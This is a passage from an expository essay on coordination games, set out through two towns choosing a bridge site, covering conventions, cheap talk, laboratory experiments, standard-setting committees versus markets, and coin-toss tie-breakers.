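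Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that a shared belief is true. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common knowledge condition altogether, and the towns can coordinate with less, as they could with one fairly reliable letter. But Lewis shows that the infinite hierarchy needn't be an obstacle. The more demanding assumption is that the towns draw the same conclusion from the same row of bridges.

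### Where the first bridge goes

The definition describes a convention that already exists. To explain how one begins, Lewis borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is salient. Lewis thinks people first hit on a solution by chance, by agreement or because it is salient. Their success makes it more salient the next time, and precedent gradually turns it into a convention.

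Pure reasoning is unlikely to work as well. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to work out from a game's structure alone which equilibrium rational players would choose. Under their theory, two people who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants should each choose at random, so the theory can't explain why real people manage to meet.

Margaret Gilbert argues that salience alone gives nobody a reason to choose an option, because they can't assume that others will choose it. Brian Skyrms asks how it becomes common knowledge that everyone will choose the salient option. These objections are weaker once a precedent exists. Schelling's respondents had never met anyone under those rules before, while towns with five bridges at A have seen each other build there five times.

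Sugden points out, however, that any series of precedents fits many patterns, and people will coordinate only if they extend it in the same way. Suppose the first three bridges all went to A. That fits the pattern "always build at A", but it also fits "three bridges for one town, then three for the other". Agent 2 has a reason to find the second pattern more natural. Sugden concludes that learning from experience can't replace salience, because people need a shared sense of which patterns to extend before experience can teach them the same thing.

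Lewis's account therefore offers little to two towns about to build their first and only bridge, unless some feature of the sites stands out to both.

### Gilbert and Gauthier on agreement

Gilbert's wider complaint is that Lewis's definition leaves out what people owe each other and what they ought to do. A social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few of its members still send them, but Lewis's definition excludes this because too few people conform. Lewis did argue that conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one acts against their own preferences and other people's, and others will probably disapprove. Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, and that a group of rational people could satisfy Lewis's definition without regarding the convention as a norm.

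Gilbert argues instead that people have a convention when they jointly commit to accepting a principle of action, so that no one can withdraw alone and each owes it to the rest to comply. They don't need an explicit agreement, but each must openly show readiness to commit together with the others. This would explain why agent 1 could complain of a wrong, and not just of a wasted road, if agent 2 suddenly built at B. The account is less helpful for establishing a convention between the towns in the first place, because agent 1 will gladly show that it is ready to commit to A, and agent 2 to B, but a joint commitment requires both to be ready for the same thing.

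According to Rescorla (2015), in *Notes to Convention*, David Gauthier argued in 1979 that Hume's own theory of government is a form of "hypothetical contractarianism", the kind of view that John Rawls made famous. On such a view, an arrangement is justified because people would have agreed to it, even if they never did. Hume's historical objections therefore don't apply. A hypothetical agreement also needs no procedure or earlier agreement, because nobody has to actually reach it.

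But someone still has to work out what the parties would have agreed to. That is easy if the choice is between a bridge and no bridge. If the choice is between A, B and a coin toss, the answer depends on a theory of bargaining. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, for example, give different answers when agent 1 has a quarry. Gauthier later proposed such a theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and for two people it selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. A town that would do better under Nash's solution can reasonably ask why the hypothetical parties would have agreed to Gauthier's.

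### Letting history decide

Evolutionary accounts explain how a convention can arise without a reason to choose A over B. Skyrms studies how simple signalling systems could emerge without salience, and says that which one emerges "is a matter of chance". The main tool is replicator dynamics, a model from biology in which a strategy spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the population's average.

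The bridge game shows how this works. Imagine many rivers, each with a town in agent 1's position on one bank and a town in agent 2's position on the other. Let x be the share of the first group that builds at A and y the share of the second group that does. For the first group, A pays 3y on average and B pays 2(1 − y), and for the second group the payoffs are 2x and 3(1 − x). The model then gives these rates of change:

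x grows at rate x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

y grows at rate y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

When x and y add up to exactly 1, the two rates cancel and the sum stays at 1, so a sum that starts on one side of 1 never crosses to the other. If it starts above 1, nearly all the towns eventually build at A, and if it starts below 1, nearly all build at B, even if no town found either site salient. For example, starting shares of 70% and 35% lead to A, while 60% and 35% lead to B.

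One objection is that people may not behave like this, since they don't inherit their building plans. Defenders reply that people copy what is popular or successful, or repeat what worked for them. In another model, fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the other's past record. In the bridge game, this can prevent the towns from ever coordinating. Suppose they build every year and each starts at its favourite site, agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B. In the second year, each builds where the other built in the first, so they miss again. If each town also chooses its favourite whenever the two sites look equally good, they miss every year, because their records are mirror images and they always choose opposite sites.

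A single mistake would let them coordinate. If agent 1 stubbornly or absent-mindedly builds at A in the second year, the towns match there, and from then on both records favour A. The same mistake by agent 2 would have settled them on B permanently. The economist H. Peyton Young includes such mistakes in a model in which players usually choose a best reply but occasionally act at random.

So chance and history can break a tie that reasoning can't, without any agreement. The drawback is that the winner may owe its advantage to an accident. With A established, agent 1 does better out of every bridge, and agent 2 can't change that by acting alone. Hume noticed that a family that seized a throne by force likewise comes to seem rightful after enough time, and people obey it without asking how it got there.

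A convention need not favour one side. Skyrms and Vanderschraaf both argue that conventions can tie behaviour to an outside event, as drivers do with traffic lights. In one of Vanderschraaf's models, players look for links between what others do and what happens around them. Suppose the first few bridges happened to go to A after wet winters and to B after dry ones. Towns that noticed this could come to expect the pattern, and if half the winters were wet, each bridge would be equally likely to go to A or B. But the towns might just as easily have learned a pattern that put nine bridges out of ten at A.

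## Talk before play when interests conflict

Two towns about to build their first bridge have no precedents to follow, but they can talk. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. One message would be enough if neither town cared which site they used, but it is less clear what talk can do when they want different sites.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) suggests two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. Agent 1's message "we're building at A" passes both tests. If agent 2 believes it and heads for A, agent 1 does best by building there too. And if agent 1 were heading for B instead, it wouldn't want agent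 2 at A.

Agent 2's "we're building at B" also passes both tests. Each message is credible alone, but if both arrive at once, neither settles where to build. Farrell and Rabin compare this to the "sidewalk shuffle" of two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side.

Talk also works only if the listener takes words in their usual sense. In theory there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every message and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language instead start from a message's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. So the towns rely on one existing convention, their language, but it doesn't favour either site.

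### Farrell's model

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. The payoffs resemble those of the bridge game, and Farrell says the analysis also covers bargaining and the choice of compatibility standards. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that the model needs the special assumption that a firm that stays out does better when its rival enters than when neither does. The towns fit the model more naturally, because a town that gives way still gets a bridge.

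Before acting, both players simultaneously announce what they intend to do. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, sets out the two assumptions that drive the result. One is that the players take the first pair of announcements that fits an equilibrium literally and ignore all others. The other is that they play a symmetric equilibrium, because nothing distinguishes one player from the other. If both towns announce the same site, they build there. If they announce different sites, they talk again, or play the mixed equilibrium if no rounds remain.

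Let v be the payoff each agent expects if the announcements in this round fail to match, and let p be the probability that each agent announces its own favourite. Agent 1 has two options:

- **Announce A.** Agent 2 also announces A with probability 1 − p, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 3. Otherwise agent 1 expects v. The total is 3(1 − p) + vp.
- **Announce B.** Agent 2 also announces B with probability p, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 2. Otherwise agent 1 expects v. The total is 2p + v(1 − p).

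Agent 1 will randomise only if the two totals are equal, which requires

p = (3 − v) / (5 − 2v)

Putting this p into either total gives the value of having one more round of talk:

(6 − v²) / (5 − 2v)

With one round, failure leads to the mixed equilibrium, so v = 1.2 and the round is worth 4.56/2.6, or about 1.75. With two rounds, failure in the first leaves one more, so v for the first round is about 1.75. Each further round works the same way. A match gives the agents 5 in total and a mismatch gives them nothing, so the chance of a bridge is their combined expected payoff divided by 5.

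| Rounds of talk | Chance that an agent opens with its favourite | Expected payoff for each agent | Chance of no bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.20 | 52% |
| 1 | 69% | 1.75 | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 1.96 | 22% |
| 3 | 96% | 2.00 | 20% |

The last payoff is really 1.998, and more rounds will never take it past 2. To see why, subtract the value of a round from 2:

2 − (6 − v²) / (5 − 2v) = (2 − v)² / (5 − 2v)

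The right-hand side is positive whenever v is below 2, so an extra round always leaves each agent with a little less than 2. At 2 each, they would collect 4 of the 5 available, so they end up without a bridge at least one time in five, however long they talk.

More talk can't remove this failure, because an agent that expects several more chances to agree loses little by insisting on its favourite now. Nearly all agreements therefore come shortly before the deadline. With three rounds, the towns agree in the first only 7% of the time. They agree in the second 28% of the time if they reach it, and in the third 43% of the time if they reach that. A fourth round added at the start would produce agreement about 0.3% of the time.

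The same algebra works for any payoffs. If each agent gets H at its own favourite site and L at the other's, the chance of failure approaches (H − L)/(H + L) as the talk gets longer. For payoffs of 2.6 and 2.4 this limit is 4%, and for payoffs of 10 and 1 it is 82%. The limit is zero only when H equals L, which agrees with Farrell's conclusion that cheap talk can't achieve complete coordination if interests conflict even slightly.

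That conclusion depends on the symmetric equilibrium, and the game with talk has many others. Farrell and Rabin describe one that is both fair and efficient. Each player says "odd" or "even", and they go to one player's favourite if the words match and to the other's if they differ. If each picks a word at random, the two outcomes are equally likely, as in a coin toss. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that players would arrive at this without help, and think each would more likely argue for its own favourite.

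### What an agent can secure by giving up

The limit of 2 in Farrell's model is also a lower bound in a more general one. *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (Rabin, 1994) considers any two-player game in which both players know all the payoffs. If they talk for a long time and are in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in its worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. This payoff is called the Pareto meet minimum, and in the bridge game it is 2 for each town. Farrell and Rabin explain informally that the worst a player can do is to give up and tell the other, "You choose."

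Rabin treats this as only a lower limit. An equilibrium in which both towns always announce A also satisfies it and gives agent 1 a payoff of 3.

Equilibrium is a strong assumption here. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, Rabin used two concepts. In a negotiated equilibrium, players know each other's strategies exactly, except for the outcomes of any random choices, and are assured of the Pareto meet minimum. Under negotiated rationalizability, players act sensibly on beliefs that may be mistaken, and they are not assured of this minimum.

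Suppose agents 1 and 2 are each sure that the other will yield at the last moment, so both hold out until the talking stops. If each still expects the other to yield, they build at different sites and get nothing. Either could have got 2 by yielding.

It is hard to see how the towns could rule this out by talking, because the talk was meant to align their expectations, and Rabin's guarantee applies only if they already have correct expectations about how the talk will go. Farrell saw this difficulty, and in later work he did not assume equilibrium in the game with communication because that would beg the question. Crawford (2017) says in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* that players might reach equilibrium through long experience of similar games or through elaborate reasoning about each other. Towns with one bridge to build don't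 have that experience, and Crawford thinks the reasoning is too complex to be plausible in many cases.

The weaker concept also seems to fit people's behaviour fairly well. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) adapted Rabin's non-equilibrium model to laboratory data on the battle of the sexes and bargaining. According to Crawford's survey, most of the results satisfied the restrictions that negotiated rationalizability implies.

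Agents can do better if they negotiate over fewer options. In *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin restricts negotiation to a focal set of equilibria and explores how this can make the outcome more efficient. For instance, if both towns assumed that only a fair coin toss was worth discussing, they would have nothing left to argue about. Crawford reports a similar effect in bargaining experiments by the economist Alvin Roth, where free discussion focused people's expectations on one or two norms of fairness. The norms helped because people already held them when the discussion began, so two towns with different norms would first have to argue about which options to consider.

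Talk is more effective in other models. In Jamison's, players can send unlimited messages and form beliefs by a version of fictitious play. Meaningful talk then leads to a Nash equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players also talk optimally. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, find that players never miscoordinate in equilibria that survive renegotiation. The mixed equilibrium could hardly survive it, since both towns prefer either site to an expected payoff of 1.2. But this assumes that the towns can move together to a better outcome, which is what they had trouble doing in the first place.

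### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a message can be self-committing and still give the listener no information. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

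Artemis says, "I plan to hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she will hunt stag, because the stag is then worth 9 to her and rabbits only 8. But suppose she has already decided on rabbits. She would still like Calliope to go after the stag, since rabbits are then worth 8 to her rather than 7. She would say the same thing either way, so Aumann concludes that Calliope should ignore what she says.

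The objection doesn't apply to a plain announcement of a site in the bridge game, because that announcement is self-signalling. But towns that are haggling also say things like "we'll build at A whatever you do". A town that privately expects to give way would still like the other to believe this, so the other town learns little from it about how stubborn the first one is. The same is true of most of what negotiators say about how firm they are.

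Farrell and Rabin admit the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Experiments mostly support them. In one stag hunt experiment covered by Crawford's survey, pairs almost never coordinated on the stag without talk. They did so 53% of the time when one player could send a message, and 90% when both could.

That experiment wasn't quite a test of Aumann's claim, because a player hunting rabbits had no reason to care what the other hunted. When Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton gave players a reason to care, people said they would hunt the stag just as often, but listeners trusted them far less. Charness also tested Aumann's conjecture, but found a lot of coordination when players sent their message before choosing what to do. A speaker who hasn't yet decided to hunt rabbits has nothing to hide, so the order may matter.

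Crawford suggests another reason for the gap between argument and evidence. Aumann's analysis limits the players to a fixed list of messages. Real people can admit that hunting the stag is risky, explain why they think it is worth the risk, and ask what the other player intends. Crawford cites an experiment in which natural language worked much better than fixed messages, and notes that game theorists have no good model of the difference.

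### Two speakers do worse than one

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1989) ran the best-known laboratory test of talk under conflict, reported in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. Participants played a symmetric battle of the sexes under four conditions: no communication, one message from one player, one round of messages from both players, and three rounds from both. A message could state only which action the sender planned to take. In experiments of this kind, the experimenters explain the game publicly, pair people anonymously with randomly changing partners, and pay them according to their payoffs in the game.

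Crawford gives these rates of coordination:

| Communication allowed | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player, one round | 95% |

The results for two speakers look much as Farrell's model predicts. Talk helps, more rounds help a little more, and a large share of pairs still fail to coordinate. Crawford calls the results very close to predictions based on Farrell's work. However, according to Farrell and Rabin, many players announced actions that were neither self-signalling nor self-committing, apparently in the hope of an attractive payoff outside any equilibrium. Two-way talk might have worked somewhat better without such announcements.

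When only one player spoke, the pairs nearly always ended up at the speaker's favourite outcome. Only 2% of speakers named the other action.

Whether one-way or two-way talk works better depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the players want the same thing and need reassurance, so it helps to hear from both. In the battle of the sexes, they need one player to break the tie, and the tie returns if the other speaks too. Agents who don't know which kind of problem they face may therefore choose the wrong way to talk.

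A more recent experiment, reported in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), suggests that speakers are not simply self-serving. Each player got 1 from coordinating on their favourite action and either 0.65 or 0.9 from coordinating on the other, and only that player knew which. Ideally, a player with the 0.9 value would give way to one with the 0.65 value, because they lose less by doing so. But a selfish speaker would always claim to have the low value, so in theory a listener should learn nothing when only one player speaks.

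About 80% of reports were still truthful. When a lone speaker admitted to having the high value, the pair tended to coordinate on the listener's favourite. Payoffs were highest with one speaker, lower with two and lowest with none. Two speakers could use their reports to coordinate if they reported different values, but if they reported the same value they had to guess, and the theory predicts that they then fail to coordinate about half the time.

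### Choosing who speaks

Based on this, the towns could let only one of them talk, but in the experiments, the experimenters chose the speaker. Farrell and Rabin make a similar exception for couples who both know "who's in charge", and add that where this is unclear, a rigid social convention may work better than talk.

Santos (1991) replaced Farrell's simultaneous announcements with sequential ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that Santos (2000) reached results analogous to Rabin's for alternating announcements, so taking turns can provide the same kind of floor. But taking turns isn't necessarily fairer, because the order can decide who gets more than the floor.

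Suppose agent 1 names a site, agent 2 replies, and the two must then build. If agent 1 says A, agent 2 can reply A and get 2, or reply B and fall back on the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.2, so it replies A. If agent 1 has one more turn, agent 2 can answer A with B. Agent 1 must then choose between 2 and 1.2, so it accepts B. Whoever speaks second to last gets its favourite site, so two agents that understood this would disagree about how many turns to allow.

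*The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019) examines several ways of talking, including chats in which players take turns and write what they like. In its model, players ignore everything said unless they reach an agreement that leaves both at least as well off as they would be without it. The model predicts that talk is effective in the battle of the sexes but futile in Chicken, a similar game in which each player does better if both give way than if only that player does. The experiments strongly supported this prediction.

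A change to the bridge game shows why. If the towns got 2.1 each, instead of nothing, when each built at the other's favourite site, the mixed equilibrium would be worth about 2.07 to each. A town asked to settle for 2 would do better to pretend it had heard nothing, so the towns could not agree on either site. The higher payoff would therefore leave them worse off, averaging 2.07 instead of the 2.5 they averaged when talk led them to one of the two sites.

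Agents may disagree about whether to talk at all. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, a level-2 player expects to meet a level-1 player, and so on. If nobody can talk, a level-1 town builds at its favourite site, a level-2 town expects this and gives way, and a level-3 town expects that and builds at its favourite. The level-3 town prefers silence because it expects to get its way if nobody talks, but only half the time if chance decides who can speak. If both towns are level-3, each builds at its own favourite site and they get no bridge. In this model, one-way talk still raises average payoffs in the battle of the sexes, even though a level-3 town expects to do better without it.

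Players may not follow an outsider's suggestion if it favours one of them. In an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio, players who couldn't talk to each other received a public suggestion about which equilibrium to play. Coordination rose from 40% to 98% when the suggestion was efficient and treated the players equally, but only 16% of pairs followed a suggestion that favoured one player. An outsider could help the towns by recommending something even-handed, but neither A nor B treats them equally.

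Suppose, finally, that the towns try to settle the matter themselves, and each decides at the same moment whether to speak or to listen. If exactly one speaks, they build at its favourite site, which gives that town 3 and the other 2. If both speak they contradict each other, and if both listen they hear nothing, so either way they fall back on the mixed equilibrium. These are the payoffs of one round in Farrell's model, with speaking in place of announcing a favourite and listening in place of giving way. In the symmetric equilibrium, choosing a speaker this way is therefore worth 1.75 to each town. A further stage, to decide who chooses the speaker, would raise that to 1.96, and another to just under 2. However many stages the towns add, they will still fail to build a bridge at least one time in five.

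## Committees and bandwagons in the choice of a standard

In Farrell's 1987 model the towns can only talk, and at the deadline they must build whether or not they have agreed. The dispute could end in other ways if the towns could keep meeting until one gave way, or if one could stop talking and start building.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for firms to choose a compatibility standard, a shared design that lets different companies' products work together. In a committee, firms negotiate before any of them makes an irrevocable choice. In what the paper calls the market, one firm commits to a technology without negotiation, and coordination succeeds if the others join the bandwagon. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even allowing for the value of speed.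 A hybrid, in which firms can both negotiate and commit unilaterally, does better than the committee alone.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the payoffs in such a dispute. Both firms get a basic payoff if each adopts its own favourite technology, and a higher one if they share a standard. A firm also gets a private bonus if the shared standard is its favourite. The bridge game has this form, with a basic payoff of 0, a shared payoff of 2 and a bonus of 1. With the towns' payoffs, a simple version of the three methods produces the same ranking as Farrell and Saloner's model. Suppose each round of waiting makes any later bridge worth 10% less.

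### Meeting until somebody gives way

In the committee version, the towns meet once a round, and each either insists on its own site or gives way. If exactly one gives way, they build at the other's site. Otherwise they meet again in the next round. There is no deadline, and nobody builds until they agree.

Let V be the payoff each town expects at the start of a meeting. If the meeting fails, the towns face the same situation one round later, which is worth 0.9V. Each meeting works like a round of talk in Farrell's model, where a round is worth (6 − v²)/(5 − 2v) if failure is worth v. Putting 0.9V in place of v gives

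V = (6 − 0.81V²) / (5 − 1.8V)

The solution is about 1.96. (The equation's other root is above 3, which is more than both towns could get.) Each town insists 84% of the time, so only 27% of meetings succeed. The towns always get a bridge eventually, but it takes 3.7 meetings on average.

This is a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to quit loses. Suppose the towns can concede at any moment, a year's delay reduces a deal's value by a fraction r, and each town concedes at a rate of λ a year. A town that holds out a little longer postpones the payoff of 2 it could have had by conceding, so it loses 2r a year. But the other town may concede first, which would raise the waiting town's payoff from 2 to 3. This happens at a rate of λ a year, so the expected gain from waiting is λ a year. A town is willing either to hold out or to concede only if the loss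 equals the expected gain, so λ = 2r.

At r = 5%, each town concedes at a rate of 10% a year, and the dispute lasts five years on average. Less patient towns settle sooner but lose more from each year of delay. These two effects cancel, so the dispute destroys a fifth of the bridge's value whatever r is. Each town's expected payoff is therefore 2, the same as if it had conceded on the first day.

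The loss in Farrell's talk model also has a limit of a fifth, and the two models' losses match for other payoffs too. The towns lose this share in the talk model because some bridges never get built, and in the committee because every bridge is built late.

### Building first

In each round of the market version, each town either starts building at its favourite site or waits. A town can't undo its decision to build. If only one town builds, the other follows at once, because a bridge at the wrong site is worth 2 and no bridge is worth 0. If both build in the same round, they never get a bridge. If neither does, they face the same choice in the next round. Farrell and Simcoe call this a "grab-the-dollar" game.

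Let p be the probability that each town builds in a given round. Building yields 3 if the other town waits and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3(1 − p). Waiting yields 2 if the other town builds. If neither builds, they face the same choice a round later, which is worth 0.9V now, so the expected value of waiting is 2p + 0.9V(1 − p). The towns randomise only if these expected values are equal, and V is then their common value. This gives p of about 42% and V of about 1.75.

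The market takes only 1.5 rounds on average, but 26% of the time both towns build at once and end up with two useless roads and no bridge. The committee is slower but does better, because if both towns insist in a meeting, they lose only a round. Its lead shrinks as rounds get shorter. If a round of waiting reduces the payoff by 1% instead of 10%, the committee is worth 2.00 to each town and the market 1.96.

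In the hybrid, each round starts with a meeting, and if it fails, each town can build before the next meeting. The calculation combines the other two. After a failed meeting, the chance to build is worth 6/(5 − 0.9V) to each town, and this value replaces v in the formula for a meeting.

| Method | Average number of rounds | Chance of no bridge | Expected payoff for each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3.7 | 0% | 1.96 |
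| Market | 1.5 | 26% | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 1.5 | 17% | 1.99 |

The threat of unilateral building makes the towns more stubborn, and each now insists in 90% of meetings. But a failed meeting no longer has to mean another round of waiting, because one town will often build and the other will follow. The benefit of less delay outweighs the harm from clashes.

Farrell and Saloner also find that the hybrid looks more like a committee when coordination matters more relative to the conflict. The towns show the same pattern. With payoffs of 3 and 2, 27% of disputes end in a meeting and the rest end with somebody building. The share that end in a meeting rises to 72% when the payoffs are closer, at 2.6 and 2.4.

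All these figures assume that the towns behave alike. The committee also has equilibria in which one town never concedes, so the other concedes at once, and the market has equilibria in which one town always builds first. These equilibria waste nothing, and they are plausible if everybody already regards one party as the natural leader, but the bridge game gives no reason to regard either town that way.

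### Rules that shorten the wait

A coin toss on the first day would give each town 2.5, more than any of the three methods. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, point out that an immediate random choice also beats the committee in the symmetric 1988 model. But in that model neither standard is better. If one were, a coin toss would pick the worse standard half the time, and a slow committee might avoid that mistake.

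To see when the wait is worthwhile, they suppose that two sponsors each have a proposal and that only the sponsor knows its quality, q. If a proposal wins, its sponsor gets W × q and the other sponsor gets L × q, where W is larger than L. They measure vested interest by

v = (W − L) / L

so payoffs in the ratio 3 to 2 give v = 0.5. The sponsors can't pay each other to concede. Standards organisations discourage such payments, which might break antitrust law and would tempt firms to submit weak proposals in the hope that somebody would buy them off.

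A sponsor with a better proposal gains more from winning, while its payoff from conceding depends only on the other proposal. It therefore holds out longer, so the sponsor of the worse proposal concedes first and the committee picks the better one. But the wait grows with vested interest, and it is longest when both proposals are good, which is also when the choice between them matters least.

Farrell and Simcoe's remedy is a neutral participant who knows nothing about the proposals' quality but can end a long dispute by choosing at random. Suppose sponsors with proposals of quality q are just about to concede, and let G(q) be the average quality of proposals at least that good. The neutral participant should keep waiting as long as

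G(q) > (1 + v) × q

Early on, the proposals that drop out are much worse than those that remain, so waiting gets rid of bad ones with little loss. Later the gap narrows. For example, if quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, G(q) is (1 + q)/2 and the time to step in is when q reaches 1/(1 + 2v). If v = 0.5, every sponsor with a below-average proposal would have conceded by then. The sponsors who remain prefer the coin toss to giving up.

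For the same spread of quality, the model gives the following average quality of the chosen proposal, discounted for delay. Picking the better proposal instantly would score 0.67.

| Vested interest (v) | Immediate coin toss | Committee left alone | Committee with a well-timed coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

So the committee is worth its delays when the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser, but not when the winner gets four times as much. The well-timed coin toss does best in every row, though its advantage is tiny when vested interest is low.

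In practice the neutral participant could be a government agency with a deadline, a large customer, or committee members who hold the deciding votes and have no stake in either proposal. Some voting rules allow such members to decide the outcome. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can approve a draft with a two-thirds majority, and the software consortium OASIS can approve one if no more than a quarter of its members object.

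An organisation can also reduce vested interest directly, for instance by limiting what the winner may charge for its patents. This needn't discourage firms from developing good proposals, because a smaller prize that arrives sooner can be worth more. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, considered changes to patent policy and voting rules, and also suggested starting the process early. Firms that haven't yet invested in rival designs have less to fight over, although they also have less reason to contribute technology.

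The case for the committee assumes that a firm's willingness to wait reflects the quality of its proposal, but it may reflect the firm's size instead. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard at all, and when they are, large firms can hold out longer whatever the merits of their proposals. The coin toss gives firms more reason to submit poor proposals, because these might win by luck.

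### Evidence from Internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tests whether conflict slows committees down, using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's standards. The IETF's early members were mostly academic and government researchers. As the Internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, and these participants had products and patents to protect.

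The data cover 2,601 proposals that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003 and that had at least one revision. Simcoe measures the commercial stakes by the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list over the previous year, and calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Time to consensus runs from a proposal's first submission to its final revision.

A simple correlation between commercial participation and delay could mislead, since commercially important groups might just have harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore uses as a control group the documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but firms have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe then estimates how much more delay rises with commercial participation for standards than for these documents.

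Standards took 774 days on average, against 595 for the other published documents. In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the control group. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, so commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard.

The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days when he accounts for authors moving disputed proposals out of the standards track, which would make the remaining standards look less contentious than they were. The effect is largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were innovating fastest.

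Simcoe's results on concessions are less certain. Having an academic or non-profit author widened the gap between standards and other documents by about five months, perhaps because such authors had less to offer opponents in exchange for their support. Within working groups the estimate drops to about three months and is no longer statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that committees slow down when their members have more at stake, but weaker evidence for the war of attrition, because Simcoe's own model is different. In it, proposals improve while the members argue, and members can win over opponents with concessions. Some delay is then useful, and it becomes excessive only if members both disagree about who should win and find concessions costly. Simcoe also doesn't estimate what the delays cost users or compare the committees with a market, so Farrell and Saloner's ranking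 of the two remains a theoretical result. Farrell and Simcoe say there is little evidence on how the methods compare in practice.

### Choosing between a committee and a market

Building first avoids the regress because it needs no earlier agreement. Once agent 1's road is under way, agent 2 only has to compare 2 with 0, without accepting a procedure or agent 1's right to choose the site. Commitment therefore settles the disagreement without a procedure, which premise 1 of the regress argument rules out.

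The drawback of a bandwagon is that the two sides may commit to different standards. Theory suggests that markets may tip towards a single standard, but Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, point to many prominent cases in which incompatible systems persisted. A side that knows the other is about to commit also has a reason to commit sooner, and a clash becomes more likely if both reason this way.

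A committee in its simplest form needs hardly any agreement on rules, because members can hold out until one of them gives up. To shorten the dispute, however, they have to adopt rules, and they have reasons to disagree about which ones. Farrell and Simcoe find that sponsors would often favour a well-timed coin toss before they knew how good their own proposals were. Once they know, those with better proposals want the committee to argue for longer, so the rule is unlikely to get unanimous support. Buchanan and Tullock's hope that uncertainty would lead people to agree on a constitution faces the same difficulty if the uncertainty has already gone.

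Members can still disagree about what counts as consensus. ISO's definition requires that there be no sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests", but does not specify which interests are important. The IETF requires "rough consensus" but does not formally define it. The working group's chair decides whether the group has reached it, and a steering group reviews comments and appeals. This works as long as the members accept the chair and the steering group, but a firm that expects to lose may look for a friendlier organisation. To prevent this within the IETF, the steering group must approve new working groups.

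Farrell and Simcoe run into the regress when they ask how an industry chooses between a committee and a market. They write that this choice can be a coordination problem too, "creating an element of circularity". They avoid the problem by taking as given whether a technology has a dominant firm or several firms share control. A dominant firm can impose a standard or delegate the choice. They also observe that for many technologies the method of setting standards, or even the organisation that sets them, stays the same for a long time. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, has managed compatibility between countries' telecommunications since 1865. Firms that turn to it today don't need to agree again on where to negotiate, much as Lewis's precedents spare people from agreeing on a convention.

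Without a precedent, two evenly matched towns could still agree on a method. Under each method in the first table, the two towns have equal expected payoffs, so both would choose the hybrid. But suppose one town, agent 1, can build faster and is sure to finish first. In the market, agent 1 then gets 3 and agent 2 gets 2. Even agent 2 does slightly better than the 1.96 it would expect from an evenly matched committee or the 1.99 from an evenly matched hybrid.

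Each town would therefore rather follow an acknowledged leader than fight as an equal. But each would like to be the leader, so the towns face the bridge game again when they choose one.

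## Lotteries and shared randomness as tie-breakers

Each town wants to be the leader, and a fair public coin toss can decide which one is. This gives each town an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 1.99 from the best mixture of meeting and building first.

Nobody has to enforce the result. Suppose the coin lands on A and each town expects the other to follow it. Agent 2 has lost the toss, but it still builds at A, because that gives it 2 and building at B gives it nothing. This works only because the towns want to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin toss that assigned both players to cooperate would have no effect, because each would still do better by defecting.

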